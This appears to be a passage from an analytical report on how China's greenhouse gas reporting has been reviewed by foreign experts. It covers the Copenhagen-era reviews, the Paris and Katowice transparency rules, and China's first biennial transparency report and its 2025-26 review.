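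The questions about policies were more productive. China had listed separate emission savings for wind power, solar power and non-fossil energy as a whole. When asked, it said it had not added these savings together because some might be counted twice. The experts also could not tell whether the listed savings included those from Kyoto projects, which had earned China credits for 695 million tonnes. If they did, China and the foreign buyers of those credits might both claim the same reductions.

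The experts could not tell how China verified the individual measures in its report. China replied that its system tracked the combined results of all its measures, and it asked for help verifying individual ones. The admission was significant because in Copenhagen China had offered its own accounting in place of outside scrutiny. The experts recorded the gap as a training need and still gave China a "yes" for its description of domestic verification.

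The experts were consistently polite. Where China had left something out, they noted that including it "could further enhance the transparency" of the report. They commended China for setting up a national inventory system and for helping other developing countries. Overall, they found the report "mostly consistent" with the guidelines and "mostly transparent".

The summary itself also contained an error. Its main text says that a Chinese energy-saving programme cut emissions by 1.9 gigatonnes over five years, but its conclusions give the figure as 1.9 gigagrams, which is a million times smaller. The experts and Chinese officials spent ten months on the text between them without correcting the error.

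### "Not mandatory"

The second team had eight members, six of them from non-Annex I countries, and found that China's reporting had improved. China now specified which international guidelines it had used for each part of the inventory, supplied the missing information on forests and land, and reported the difference between its two fuel calculations. The number of "partly" marks for the inventory fell from five to one. The experts' questions may have helped, but China was also preparing a fuller national communication and might have made some of these changes anyway.

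The number of noes stayed at six. When pressed on the remaining gaps, China gave almost the same answer four times. It said that the rules did not make the information mandatory and that it was short of staff and money, so it had not made the work a priority. It gave this answer about indirect greenhouse gases, updating its older inventories, and its earlier figures for forests and land.

Emission factors matter most for anyone trying to check China's emissions figures. China had used its own factors for many sources instead of the international defaults, but it published only where the factors came from and not their values, so an outsider cannot repeat the calculation.

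China told the experts that it had not given priority to calculating these values, which sounds odd because it had used the factors to produce the inventory. It may have meant that its compilers used many separate factors for different fuels and industries and had not averaged them into national ones. Even so, China could have published the separate factors.

China also used the process to put its grievances about rich countries on record. It said that some countries blocked exports of advanced climate technology, and that equipment sometimes could not get through customs even when the supplier wanted to sell it. The experts suggested that China describe these problems in its next report. China also estimated that it needed 56 trillion yuan between 2016 and 2030 to meet its climate goals, and reported receiving about $5.2 billion in grants and cheap loans, mostly loans, since 2010.

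### What could an outsider learn from the reports?

The two summaries allow a check that neither team carried out. In the first report, China's emissions for 2005, leaving out forests and land, were 7,467 million tonnes. For the second, China recalculated that year. The second team published the total for 2014, 12,301 million tonnes, and the increase since 2005, 53.5 per cent, from which one can work out the new figure:

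12,301 ÷ 1.535 = about 8,014 million tonnes

China had raised its estimate of its 2005 emissions by about 547 million tonnes, or 7 per cent. The revision probably reflects both wider coverage and new energy statistics, since the first team noted that China had changed its energy data for that year. Because 2005 is the base year for China's carbon intensity target, a higher estimate for that year makes later cuts look larger, other things being equal. The experts noted that China had recalculated its 2005 emissions but did not comment on the size of the change.

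The figure for forests and land changed proportionally more. China raised its estimate of what they absorbed in 2005 from 421 million tonnes to 766 million. This offset most of the upward revision in emissions, so net emissions for 2005 rose by about 200 million tonnes. Better methods may well justify both changes, but an examiner in Bonn had no independent measurement of Chinese forests or coal to check them against.

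The estimates of emission savings were harder still to test. China worked out how much energy it had saved from the fall in energy use per unit of economic output. It then multiplied the saving by emissions per unit of energy, taken from its 2005 inventory. A small error in the output figure can produce a large error in the saving. Suppose a country used one unit of energy for each unit of output in the base year, and now produces 100 units of output with 90 units of energy:

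- With the correct output figure, the country has saved 100 − 90 = 10 units of energy.
- If its statisticians overstate output by 5 per cent, the saving appears to be 105 − 90 = 15 units.

A 5 per cent error in output makes the saving look 50 per cent larger. The first team asked China to explain its emission factors more fully but did not question the output figures, even though Lee and others had raised doubts about Chinese statistics.

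The checklist could also make a report look more complete than it was. For its main target, the cut in carbon intensity, China entered a slash, its mark for unavailable information, instead of an estimate of the emissions avoided. The second team still gave a "yes" for results. It also gave a "yes" for technology support received, although it had found no detailed information on the subject.

Still, the process gave outsiders much information they had lacked in 2009. China had published official emissions figures for 2010, 2012 and 2014, named the agencies responsible for them, and answered written questions from foreigners about its methods. Anyone could compare one report with the next and see where the figures had changed. But the experts had no power to demand the underlying data, so they could still miss a consistent error in the coal figures.

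China provided nearly everything the rules required, though late, and left out much of what was optional. It fell short on seven items on the second inventory checklist. The guidelines only encouraged six of these or left them to the country's discretion, including the indirect gases and a consistent series of past emissions. The other was the age of the inventory, the only one of the seven covered by a binding rule.

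## How did China come to accept common rules in Paris and Katowice?

While foreign experts were analysing China's first biennial update report, governments were negotiating a system to replace that process. They adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015 and most of its detailed rules, the Paris rulebook, in Katowice, Poland, three years later. China now has to report and face review under the same rules as the United States and the European Union, although developing countries may follow looser versions of some rules.

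### The talks with Washington

In January 2014 the American Secretary of State, John Kerry, asked Todd Stern for a new climate project with China. A member of Stern's staff suggested that the two presidents jointly announce the targets they would take to Paris. Stern told Georgetown University that he had doubted China would agree, because it valued its standing among developing countries. But the Chinese were interested, and the two governments negotiated for nine months without a leak. Each had to be comfortable with the other's target before its president would join the announcement.

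Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made the announcement in Beijing that November. China named a date by which its emissions would peak, which its negotiator had called premature to discuss five years earlier. Discussing a target with Washington in advance was still a much smaller step than letting foreigners check the results.

The two presidents turned to verification in September 2015, when Xi visited Washington. In the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change*, Obama and Xi (2015) supported an "enhanced transparency system" that would include reporting and review. They added that it should be flexible for developing countries "that need it in light of their capacities".

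Each side gained something from that sentence. The 1992 convention gave every non-Annex I country lighter duties simply because it belonged to that group. The new wording offered leniency only to developing countries that needed it, which implied that some did not. But it did not specify who would decide, so China could still argue that it needed leniency.

The following month, a briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2015) pointed out that the joint statement did not commit China to the same requirements as richer countries, which already had to produce detailed reports every two years and submit them to international review.

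In the Obama administration's *Joint Statement—United States-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), the two governments called their leadership a "major contributor" to the Paris Agreement. They had an interest in saying so. Negotiators put the two governments' wording on flexibility into the agreement almost unchanged, which is better evidence of their influence.

### What Article 13 kept and what it added

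Article 13 of the Paris Agreement sets up the enhanced transparency framework. C2ES (2018) divides it into two duties to report and two kinds of examination:

- Every country must provide a greenhouse gas inventory that follows international methods.
- Every country must provide the information needed to track progress towards its own climate pledge, which negotiators call a nationally determined contribution.
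- Experts from other countries examine this information in a technical expert review.
- Other governments then question the country in a session with the cumbersome name of "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress".

Countries put the required information in a biennial transparency report. Only the poorest countries and small islands may choose what to submit and when.

The new framework applied to every country, whereas developing countries had previously faced a separate and milder process. The same kind of expert team would examine China and Germany against the same guidelines, and would also consider whether each was carrying out its pledge.

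Most of the limits on reviewers came from earlier agreements. Article 13 requires the framework to be facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty. China and India had insisted on the mention of sovereignty in Copenhagen, and in Cancún governments had agreed that the process for developing countries would also be non-intrusive and non-punitive. The Paris Agreement extended these protections to rich countries, along with a promise to avoid "undue burden".

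The Paris Agreement also has a compliance committee, but a much weaker one than the Kyoto Protocol's. It can take up a case on its own initiative if a country fails to submit a required report or to take part in questioning by other governments. C2ES notes that it must be non-adversarial and non-punitive. Unlike Kyoto's enforcement branch, it cannot suspend a country from emissions trading.

Five days after the conference, Stern described the bargaining over Article 13 in a public interview at Brookings, a Washington think tank (*Unpacking the Paris Climate Conference*, 2015). Some countries, which he did not name, had wanted about four lines promising a robust system, with the details to follow. The Americans wanted enough detail to constrain whoever wrote the guidelines, and they got about two pages. Stern told Georgetown University that the Americans were still wrestling with China two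 days before the conference ended, but he did not say over what.

The Paris Agreement makes reporting and review legally binding, but each country chooses its own target, which is not binding. The United States wanted non-binding targets as much as China did. Shortly before the final session, "should" was changed to "shall" in the paragraph on countries' targets, apparently by mistake, which would have made the targets binding. The correction delayed the session by 90 minutes, and Stern said that the Chinese supported it.

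Under the Paris Agreement, reviewers compare a country's record with a target it set for itself. This removed one of China's reasons for refusing verification in 2009, when governments were discussing a global cap that could have restricted its growth. Reviewers might embarrass China by finding that it had missed its target, but they cannot impose a stricter one.

### One set of guidelines or two?

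Governments gave themselves until 2018 to write the detailed guidelines. Carbon Brief's *COP24* describes a dispute that affected the whole rulebook. Some governments wanted a single set of rules, with flexibility for countries that needed it, and others wanted to keep separate rules for rich and poor countries.

The demand for separate rules is clearest in a related part of the rulebook, on the information that countries must publish with their pledges. According to Third World Network, the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating group that includes China, India, Iran and Saudi Arabia, wanted to give developed countries a fixed list and let developing countries choose what to provide. The Umbrella Group, which includes the United States, replied that this contradicted the Paris Agreement and would "hinder rather than build trust". C2ES reports that China and some other developing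 countries also tried to return to a sharper division between developed and developing countries in the transparency rules, but gave up late in the conference.

The European Union had long worked for an agreement that covered all countries. *Summary of the Katowice Climate Change Conference* (Allan, Antonich and colleagues, 2018) records that the EU called in Katowice for rules that followed the spirit and letter of the Paris Agreement and took account of national capacities. It describes developed countries in general as seeking common rules that would hold emerging economies equally accountable.

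The Europeans also had allies among developing countries. According to Stern, they had led a coalition with small islands and many of the poorest countries since 2011, and by the end of the Paris conference well over a hundred governments had associated themselves with it. China therefore could not easily present opposition to strong rules as the position of the whole developing world.

When delegates arrived in Katowice, their positions had hardly changed in two years, and the draft rulebook ran to 236 pages. An American, Andrew Rakestraw, and a Chinese official, Xiang Gao, jointly chaired the transparency talks, even though the Trump administration had announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Two groups of developing countries complained that one draft used "shall" for the duty to report progress on pledges, without the square brackets that mark disputed wording.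 Delegates accepted a later draft as a basis for negotiation but raised many concerns, especially about flexibility.

In the second week, ministers from Spain and South Africa took over and the talks moved behind closed doors, so outside accounts contain little about what persuaded China to give up separate guidelines. But Xie Zhenhua, the official who by Ramesh's account had banged the table in Copenhagen, explained China's position at a news conference on 13 December, two days before governments adopted the rules. *Developed countries have their own climate change commitments* (Hou, 2018), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports his remarks.

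Xie complained that rich countries were demanding more transparency when many of them had not met their emission targets or delivered the money they had promised. But he also called transparency a foundation for political trust and said that developing countries needed financial support to join a universal framework as soon as possible. He argued that each country knew its own capabilities and that developing countries should decide for themselves what flexibility they needed: "people who wear shoes know if the shoes suit them."

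The final guidelines apply to all countries, but each developing country decides for itself whether it needs flexibility. This gave China what Xie had argued for that Thursday, though not the separate guidelines it had also sought. Developing countries also got a process for examining rich countries' forecasts of future aid, and a promise that talks on a new finance goal would start in 2020. Allan and colleagues treat these financial gains as part of the bargain.

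Both sides claimed to be satisfied. According to China Daily, Xie called the package comprehensive, balanced and strong. C2ES judged that the United States had achieved its main objective, a transparency system with common rules. Third World Network (2018) stressed that flexibility would be "self-determined".

### Which rules can a developing country loosen?

The guidelines are in the annex to the UNFCCC's Decision 18/CMA.1. A developing country can use flexibility only where the annex allows it, and must usually still meet a minimum requirement. The table gives the main examples for inventories and reviews.

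| Subject | Standard rule | With flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Latest inventory year | At most two years before submission | Three years before submission |
| Earlier years | Every year from 1990 | The base year of the country's pledge, and every year from 2020 |
| Gases | Seven | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any others the country has already reported or included in its pledge or in emissions trading |
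| Main sources that need better methods | Those that together make up 95 per cent of the total | Those that together make up at least 85 per cent |
| Margin of error | A numerical estimate | A discussion in words for the main sources, if the data for a calculation are missing |
| Quality control plan | Required | Encouraged |
| Country visit | Required for some reports | The country may choose a centralized review |
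| Comments on the draft review | Within one month | Within three months |

The allowance for earlier years is generous. China's pledge is measured from 2005, so with flexibility China could leave out figures for 1990 to 2004 and 2006 to 2019, 29 years in all. Outsiders would then have official figures for 2005 and from 2020 onward, but not for most of the boom in between, unless China had published them elsewhere.

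The allowance for minor sources is tiny by comparison. Countries may skip a source if its emissions are likely to be insignificant, provided that all the skipped sources together stay below a fixed share of the national total. The limit is 0.1 per cent under the standard rule and 0.2 per cent with flexibility. Using China's reported 2014 emissions of 12,301 million tonnes:

- Standard limit: 12,301 × 0.001 = 12.3 million tonnes
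- Limit with flexibility: 12,301 × 0.002 = 24.6 million tonnes

Even with the larger limit that flexibility allows, China could hide little of its emissions. It could leave out at most another 12.3 million tonnes, a tenth of the error that the Intergovernmental Panel's 5 per cent margin allows on a billion tonnes of coal.

The new rules also require some of the information that China had declined to provide in 2019 because it was "not mandatory". A country must now recalculate earlier figures when it changes its methods, and from 2020 onwards it must report a consistent annual series. It must provide its emission factors and underlying data in as much detail as possible. Countries can still disagree about what "to the extent possible" requires, and they "should" report carbon monoxide and similar indirect gases but still don't have to.

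### How a country claims flexibility

Suppose a developing country submits its first biennial transparency report in 2024, the year it falls due. Its latest inventory must cover at least:

- Standard rule: 2024 − 2 = 2022
- With flexibility: 2024 − 3 = 2021
- Old rule for biennial update reports: 2024 − 4 = 2020

The country has figures for 2021 but not for 2022, so it decides to use flexibility. It needs nobody's permission, but its report must do three things:

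1. Name the rule to which it is applying flexibility, in this case the one on the latest inventory year.
2. Explain briefly what it lacks the capacity to do. It might say that its statistical office needs more than two years to finish the national energy accounts.
3. Estimate when it will overcome the problem, for example by its 2028 report.

The review team can check whether the report contains all three and whether the 2021 figures follow the required methods. It can also help the country work out what training it needs. It is not allowed to ask whether the statistical office could work faster, whether 2028 is too late, or whether the country could have met the standard rule.

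However, flexibility would not excuse a country whose latest inventory covered 2020. The team could then issue a "recommendation", the term for a finding that a country has not met a mandatory rule. It calls its advice on optional items an "encouragement". The annex attaches no penalty to either.

One year can make a considerable difference when emissions are changing quickly. If a country emits 12.3 billion tonnes one year and 3 per cent more the next, an inventory that stops a year early leaves out an increase of about 370 million tonnes. Other governments would learn of it two years later, in the next report.

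### When do reviewers visit?

The standard rule requires an in-country review of the first biennial transparency report and of at least two reports in every ten years. One of those two must be the report in which the country shows whether it achieved its pledge. The rule also requires an in-country review if the previous review team recommended one or if the country asks for one.

A developing country that says it needs flexibility can choose a centralized review, held outside the country, instead of a visit. The annex encourages such countries to accept a visit but does not let reviewers question their choice. A developing country can therefore avoid every required visit, including one that earlier reviewers recommended, by declaring that it lacks the capacity for a visit.

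This makes some sense for a small government, because hosting a team takes up the time of the few officials who know the figures. But countries with weak statistics also have the most to learn from experts who can meet the people compiling the data. The excuse is harder to accept from a country with large research institutes and long experience of preparing inventories.

Even a required visit takes place "with the consent of, and in close coordination with" the country under review, so it is not an inspection. As in the older reviews of Annex I countries, the experts have no right to enter a power station.

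### What may reviewers ask?

Under the annex, a review team may not make political judgments. It may not assess whether a country's pledge is ambitious enough, whether its policies are adequate, or whether a donor has given enough aid. It also may not question which indicator a country chooses to measure its progress.

That last restriction matters for China, which measures part of its progress by carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of economic output. In 2015 it set a target of cutting carbon intensity by 60 to 65 per cent from the 2005 level by 2030. Stern said at Brookings that with an intensity target, how a country calculates its economic output matters "completely". Reviewers are not allowed to tell China to choose a measure that depends less on its output figures.

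They can at least follow what happens to the numbers, because a country must update its base-year figure whenever it recalculates its inventory. China has already raised its estimate of its 2005 emissions by about 7 per cent. Set the old intensity for 2005 at 100 and suppose the current figure is 50:

- Reduction from the old base: 1 − 50/100 = 50 per cent
- Reduction from a base 7 per cent higher: 1 − 50/107 = 53 per cent

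The revision alone adds three percentage points. Under the new rules, a country must report such a recalculation, justify it, and show its effect on the trend.

Countries must cooperate with reviewers and make every reasonable effort to answer all their questions. A country may mark an answer as confidential, and the reviewers can then use the information but not publish it. It may also combine figures in its public tables to protect business or military secrets. The annex therefore lets a government disclose more to reviewers than to the public, but gives reviewers no power to force disclosure.

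After the review, any other government may submit written questions. The secretariat publishes the answers before a session that registered observers can attend and anyone can watch online. The country being questioned may object that a question is outside the session's scope. But it cannot delay the session indefinitely by withholding its report, because the secretariat must arrange one if the report is more than a year late.

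### The Glasgow tables

The Katowice decision left open how countries would lay out their figures. Governments asked their technical negotiators to design common reporting tables for adoption at the November 2020 conference in Glasgow, but the pandemic delayed the conference until November 2021.

Flexibility was again the main difficulty. In Katowice, governments had agreed on codes for table cells without a number, such as "NO" where an activity does not occur in the country and "NE" where nobody has estimated the emissions, but they had no code for numbers that a country left out under flexibility. Some developing countries wanted to drop the rows, columns or whole tables that flexibility allowed them to skip. Developed countries wanted everyone to keep the same layout, because outsiders cannot easily compare countries that fill in different tables.

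Governments adopted common tables with a new code, "FX", for cells where a developing country is using flexibility. The code was a practical way to enforce a country's duty to say which rules it is loosening. Readers can now find each gap, but they cannot tell from the code whether the country could have filled it.

### Did China concede, or did the rules move towards it?

There is strong evidence that China made a concession. In 2015 it had not promised detailed reports every two years that foreigners could review, but three years later it agreed to rules requiring them. It argued for a divided system until late in the Katowice conference, which it would be unlikely to do if the common rules already suited it. The rules also made mandatory much of what had been optional, so China gave up the answer it had used most often in 2019.

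But the Copenhagen and Cancún limits survived, and rich countries came under them too. The rules on penalties moved mostly towards China's position, because the common system has nothing like the suspension from emissions trading that countries with Kyoto targets had risked. Checks on some rich countries' inventories also became lighter. Expert teams used to review Annex I inventories every year. Under the new rules, in years when no biennial transparency report is due, the secretariat does only an initial check, called a "simplified review", and the experts follow up its findings the next year.

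The two readings fit different parts of the rules. China accepted review by foreign experts and agreed to report more. It kept control over whether the experts could visit, and it gained the right to judge its own capacity. The reporting rules were probably the larger concession, because a government can prepare for a meeting with reviewers, but anyone can use its published figures for years afterwards.

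Neither reading accounts for a third change, in the kind of target under review. In Copenhagen, China resisted verification while other governments pressed for a global limit on emissions, but by 2018 it was accepting review of a target it had chosen itself. Its consent in Katowice is therefore weak evidence that it would have accepted the same review of a target set by others.

Governments may reopen the bargain soon. They must complete a first review of the transparency guidelines by 2028, and C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) says the review should draw on experience with the reports, the expert reviews and the sessions between governments. Countries that dislike self-determined flexibility could then propose narrowing it, but China and its allies would have to agree.

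## What happened when China was reviewed under the common rules?

China submitted its first biennial transparency report on 31 December 2024, the day of the deadline, according to IEEPA's *China submitted the "First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change"* (2025). It had submitted its first biennial update report, under the old system, more than two years late. Many other governments missed the 2024 deadline. UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025) counts 88 that met it, and *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) found that 90 reports, all from non-Annex I countries, were still missing two months later.

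China had started preparing early. It began applying to the Global Environment Facility for a grant in 2020, and by August 2022 a project of the Initiative for Climate Action Transparency (ICAT) had produced a Chinese handbook explaining the Katowice rules to ministries. According to slides by Gao and colleagues, which describe the review from the Chinese side, the work involved 32 ministries and departments, more than 300 experts and over 100 meetings.

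### What did China leave out?

The report contains greenhouse gas inventories for 2005, 2020 and 2021. *Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (Chen, 2026), a set of slides for the session with other governments, puts China's net emissions in 2021 at 12,999 million tonnes, after subtracting what forests and other land absorbed. That was 4.3 per cent more than in 2020 and 70 per cent more than in 2005.

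China used flexibility on at least four rules.

| Subject | Standard rule for a report submitted in 2024 | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| Latest inventory year | 2022 | 2021 |
| Earlier years | Every year from 1990 | 2005 and 2020 |
| Projections of future emissions | Required | None |
| First review | Visit to the country | Centralized review in Bonn |

Without flexibility, China would have had to submit 33 annual inventories. It submitted three, the minimum for a developing country whose pledge starts from 2005. Its earlier reports to the United Nations contain inventories for six other years (1994, 2010, 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2018), but China did not recalculate these with the new methods and add them to the series.

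In the new report, China again changed its estimate of its 2005 emissions. The figures in its second biennial update report imply net emissions of about 7,248 million tonnes for that year (8,014 million before subtracting the 766 million that land absorbed). The new figure is 7,644 million, 5 per cent higher. Much of the increase may come from a change in how countries add up different gases. The Paris rules count a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whereas developing countries had previously counted it as 21.

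China reported its progress on five targets for 2030, and Chen updated two of the figures in June 2026.

| Target | Figure in the report | Update in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions to peak before 2030 | 11.62 billion tonnes in 2021 | None |
| Carbon intensity at least 65 per cent below 2005 | 50.9 per cent below in 2021 | None |
| About 25 per cent of energy from non-fossil sources | 17.9 per cent in 2023 | 21.7 per cent in 2025 |
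| Forest stock 6 billion cubic metres above 2005 | 6.493 billion above in 2021 | None |
| 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power | About 1,280 gigawatts in October 2024 | 1,840 gigawatts at the end of 2025 |

The most recent figures are for energy, where China is doing well. Figures for the two emissions targets stop at 2021, four and a half years before other governments could question China about them in person. The delay has an innocent explanation, since compiling an emissions inventory takes longer than counting solar farms. Still, the report shows how much wind and solar power China had two months before submitting it, but not whether China's emissions had risen or fallen in the previous three years.

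The intensity target looks fairly comfortable. If intensity in 2005 was 100, it stood at 49.1 in 2021 and must reach 35 by 2030:

- Average annual fall from 2005 to 2021: 4.3 per cent
- Average annual fall needed from 2021 to 2030: 3.7 per cent

China can meet the target while improving more slowly than before.

### A week in Bonn

Seven experts from Brazil, Cuba, El Salvador, Japan, Norway, Russia and Turkey met in Bonn from 15 to 19 September 2025. Four came from Annex I countries, compared with only two of the eight members of China's review team in 2019. Veronika Ginzburg of Russia and Mayra Rocha of Brazil led the 2025 team. Ginzburg was also its only specialist for energy, which produced about 11 billion tonnes of China's emissions in 2021, or 77 per cent of the total before subtracting what land absorbed.

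The experts had started sending written questions on 20 August, almost four weeks before they met, and asked more than 80 in all. Gao and colleagues sort them into several types. Some concerned information that China had left out. Others were about how China had collected its data and chosen its emission factors, or why it had used a particular code in a table cell. The experts also asked for sources, and China sent links to public ones.

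Since the review, Chinese officials have advised that when a rule does not apply to China or China lacks the data, its reports should explain this "instead of simply 'skipping'" the item. They also want the next report to include the explanations they gave the experts. This is more cooperative, at least on paper, than China's attitude in 2019, when it answered several requests by pointing out that the information was not mandatory.

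Gao and colleagues wrote their slides while the expert team was still preparing its report, so the slides do not give the experts' findings. The report had probably been published by March 2026, when China entered the questioning stage, because that stage normally starts with publication. For Japan, whose review took place the same month, the detailed findings are in an addendum to UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report*. Neither the Chinese slides nor the later questions from governments show how many mandatory rules, if any, the experts found China had not met. The available evidence therefore shows what China left out and which omissions flexibility allowed, but not whether the experts found the rest of China's report in order.

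### Was the lack of a visit China's choice?

Gao and colleagues describe the format of China's review as "Centralized Review, flexibility applied", meaning that China used its option to avoid the visit that normally follows a first report.

China used the option of a centralized review in Bonn, but most developing countries hosted a review team. UNFCCC (2025) lists the 50 reviews held or scheduled up to mid-December 2025, 43 in the country concerned and seven in Bonn. Of the 27 non-Annex I countries on the list, 20 received a visit, including Bhutan, the Maldives and Côte d'Ivoire. Among the larger emitters, Mexico and South Africa hosted a team, while Brazil and Indonesia, like China, had centralized reviews.

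China may never have to explain the choice. In *Proposed approaches for the BTR review issues* (2026), the UNFCCC secretariat argued that a country must explain its use of flexibility in what it reports, but not in how its review is conducted. In the latter case, the experts would only note in the introduction to their report that the country had used flexibility. This was a proposal for the lead reviewers to discuss, written eight months after China's review, but it fits the wording of the rules, which attach the duty to reporting.

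China's reasons are not explained. It had just assembled 300 experts from 32 ministries and departments, so hosting seven experts for a week would probably not have burdened it as it would a ministry with three climate officials. It may have had other reasons, such as the work of translating documents or reluctance to open its archives.

Like the 2017 and 2019 teams, the experts worked at a distance. They could ask more, because the new rules require more, but they could not go through the statistical office's files or talk in person to the people who compiled the figures. The first cycle also left open how China would treat a foreign review team on its territory. China can decline a visit next time too, even if the 2025 team recommended one.

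### What did other governments ask?

Governments could submit written questions from 8 March to 8 April 2026. Seven did, counting the European Union as one, and all seven put questions to China. UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026) contains 19 questions to China and China's answers. The 37 countries under examination received 182 questions in total, about five each on average, and China received nearly four times that average.

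Japan and the European Union both asked why the inventories stopped at 2021, and Japan also asked which sectors or statistics caused the delay. China gave both the same answer, word for word, and did not name a sector. It said that it had a vast territory and many kinds of emission sources, that different statistics came out at different times, and that checking them took time.

That omission makes the answer hard to assess. The delay may well be real for farms and forests. It is less convincing for energy, by far the largest source of emissions, because in another answer China quoted its statistical bureau's figure for the non-fossil share of energy use in 2025, only months after the year ended. That share is much simpler to calculate than a full inventory, but it does require a total for energy use. China also told Canada that it annually surveys producers of fluorinated gases, powerful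 greenhouse gases used mainly in cooling.

When South Korea asked about the years before 2020, China replied that it had no consistent annual statistics for all five inventory sectors going back to 1990, and gave land as its example. This makes sense for the earliest years. China told the European Union that it tracks each piece of land over a 20-year interval to see whether its use has changed, for example from field to forest, so an inventory for 1990 would need land records from 1970. But an inventory for 2015 would need records only from 1995, and China also told the EU that it had reclassified its land data for all years before 2019 so that they matched. China's explanation is therefore much more convincing for the 1990s than for the 2010s, when its emissions were already the largest in the world.

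New Zealand and the European Union raised the absence of projections. China said it had no official model and lacked long data series. It said its progress was "not enough" to include projections in its second report either. It hopes to develop them in the "mid-to-long term", with foreign support.

Yet China did estimate its future funding needs. According to Chen's slides, meeting its climate goals would cost 25.2 trillion yuan from 2024 to 2030 and 243 trillion from 2031 to 2060. When Canada asked where such figures came from, China said it had reviewed studies by universities, a bank and its own climate research institute. It could have summarised published emission scenarios in the same way. An official projection would be more awkward, though, because it would show when China expects its emissions to peak and at what level. China has promised only that its carbon dioxide emissions will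 peak before 2030.

China also omitted carbon dioxide that companies capture and store underground. The European Union understood that commercial storage was already operating in China. China answered that its projects were still moving from trials to commercial use and did not yet produce reliable statistics. It added that the Intergovernmental Panel's 2006 guidelines lacked detailed methods for leaks from transport and storage. The guidelines do have a chapter on the subject, but its method for storage relies on monitoring each site, which China said it had not yet done.

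Canada asked the most questions, six, including one about how China calculates carbon intensity. China replied that its report had compared energy-related carbon dioxide with economic output. It was now widening the measure to include carbon dioxide from some industrial uses of fuel, such as the coal and gas used as raw materials for ammonia and methanol. Its list does not mention the carbon dioxide that limestone gives off in cement kilns. Researchers at iGDP, a Beijing think tank that had examined the report in *Assessing China's NDC Progress* (2025), later argued that the wider coverage strengthens China's efforts in the long run. The 50.9 per cent figure therefore rests on the narrower measure. China's answer did not give the equivalent figure under the wider one, which readers will need for comparison with later figures.

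The remaining questions from Japan, South Korea and the EU were mostly about policy, and China answered them readily:

- Japan asked whether China would raise its 2030 target for wind and solar power, since it had already met it. China said no, and pointed to its new target of 3,600 gigawatts by 2035.
- South Korea asked how China would speed up its move away from fossil fuels. China replied that new renewable generation had covered the whole increase in electricity use in 2025.
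- South Korea also asked about China's carbon market, where only large emitters may trade. China plans to admit some financial institutions, but gave no date.
- The EU asked how China kept its definitions of land consistent over time. This produced the most technical of the 19 answers, with 12 main categories of land and 73 subdivisions.

China was most open about its methods and achievements, and vaguest about when it would stop needing flexibility. In its answers, it never gave a year by which it would meet the standard rule on inventories or publish projections.

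The session followed in Bonn on 13 June. According to UNFCCC's *Third working group session of the Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026), China shared a three-hour meeting with seven other countries, among them Bhutan and the Maldives. That left an average of 22 minutes per country for the presentation and questions. Over the three days governments asked 148 questions, and UNFCCC's *Procedural summary report on the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress* (2026) records that 42 of them were left for written replies because time ran out.

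Two of those were for China. In UNFCCC's *Written responses by China* (2026), it told the Cook Islands about its aid to other developing countries and answered a Canadian question about the remaining role of coal. China said that coal's share of its energy use had fallen from 72.4 per cent two decades ago to 53.2 per cent in 2024. It did not say how much coal it burned. The share can fall while the quantity rises:

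72.4 ÷ 53.2 = 1.36

China burned more coal at the end of those two decades than at the beginning if its total energy use grew by more than 36 per cent. Energy use almost certainly grew by more than that, given that net emissions rose by 70 per cent between 2005 and 2021 alone. Canada had no chance to follow up under the format.

### Real change or the bare minimum?

The strongest evidence of change is how China organises the work. In 2019 it apparently still treated each inventory as a separate project. It now has a Work Plan for Preparing Climate Change Transparency Compliance Reports, issued in 2025, which sets out who is responsible for what. Gao and colleagues describe an online platform where officials handle reviewers' questions and record the answers, and they recommend starting to draft 18 to 24 months before a report is due. China would hardly need such a system if it only wanted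 to get through one review.

The Global Environment Facility helped to pay for the platform, so some of the money still comes from abroad. But lack of money is an even weaker excuse than it was in 2017. Chen's slides show that China spent about 3 trillion yuan of public money on climate-related purposes from 2020 to 2022 and received about $2.62 billion in international support. At seven yuan to the dollar, the support came to 0.6 per cent of the spending.

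China has also begun to train people from other countries. In August 2024 it ran a five-day course for foreign officials in Beijing with the European Union, according to a press release carried by Publicnow (2024). At the UNFCCC conference in November 2025 it signed a letter of intent with the secretariat, and the two held their first joint workshop in Wuhu, China, from 20 to 23 July 2026. UN Climate Change (2026) reports that 27 experts from 24 developing countries attended. They studied how to write reports, go through reviews and apply the flexibility provisions, and visited an electric car maker and a shipyard institute.

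The workshop was partly an advertisement for Chinese industry. Teaching others to fill in tables gives China a stake in the system, though it does not make China's own tables more complete. China presents itself to poorer countries as a guide to the Paris rules, so its reputation would suffer if it stopped following them, and it had shown in Copenhagen how much it cared about its standing with those countries.

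But China also submitted on the last day, gave the fewest inventory years it could, left out projections and avoided a visit, all of which it had a right to do. The simplest reading is that China takes its obligations seriously but does no more than they require. It behaved in roughly the same way under the old system, apart from the delays. The biggest change was that the Katowice rules required more of it in 2024, including a recalculated base year, consecutive annual inventories and figures on progress towards each target.

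### The second report

The second reports are due by 31 December 2026. China had not submitted one by 20 May, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026). This means little, because nearly all the documents received by then were the annual inventories that Annex I countries send every April. China submitted its first report on the day of the deadline and may well do so again.

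If China uses the same flexibility, its latest inventory must cover at least 2023, with no gaps in the series from 2020. Outsiders would then have official figures for four consecutive years for the first time. Without flexibility, the report would also have to include 2024.

The United States will not have the right to question China, because its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026. The UNFCCC does not list it among the countries that owe a second report. American negotiators had pressed harder than anyone for China to face this kind of scrutiny, but the United States asked China no questions during the review, in writing or in Bonn.

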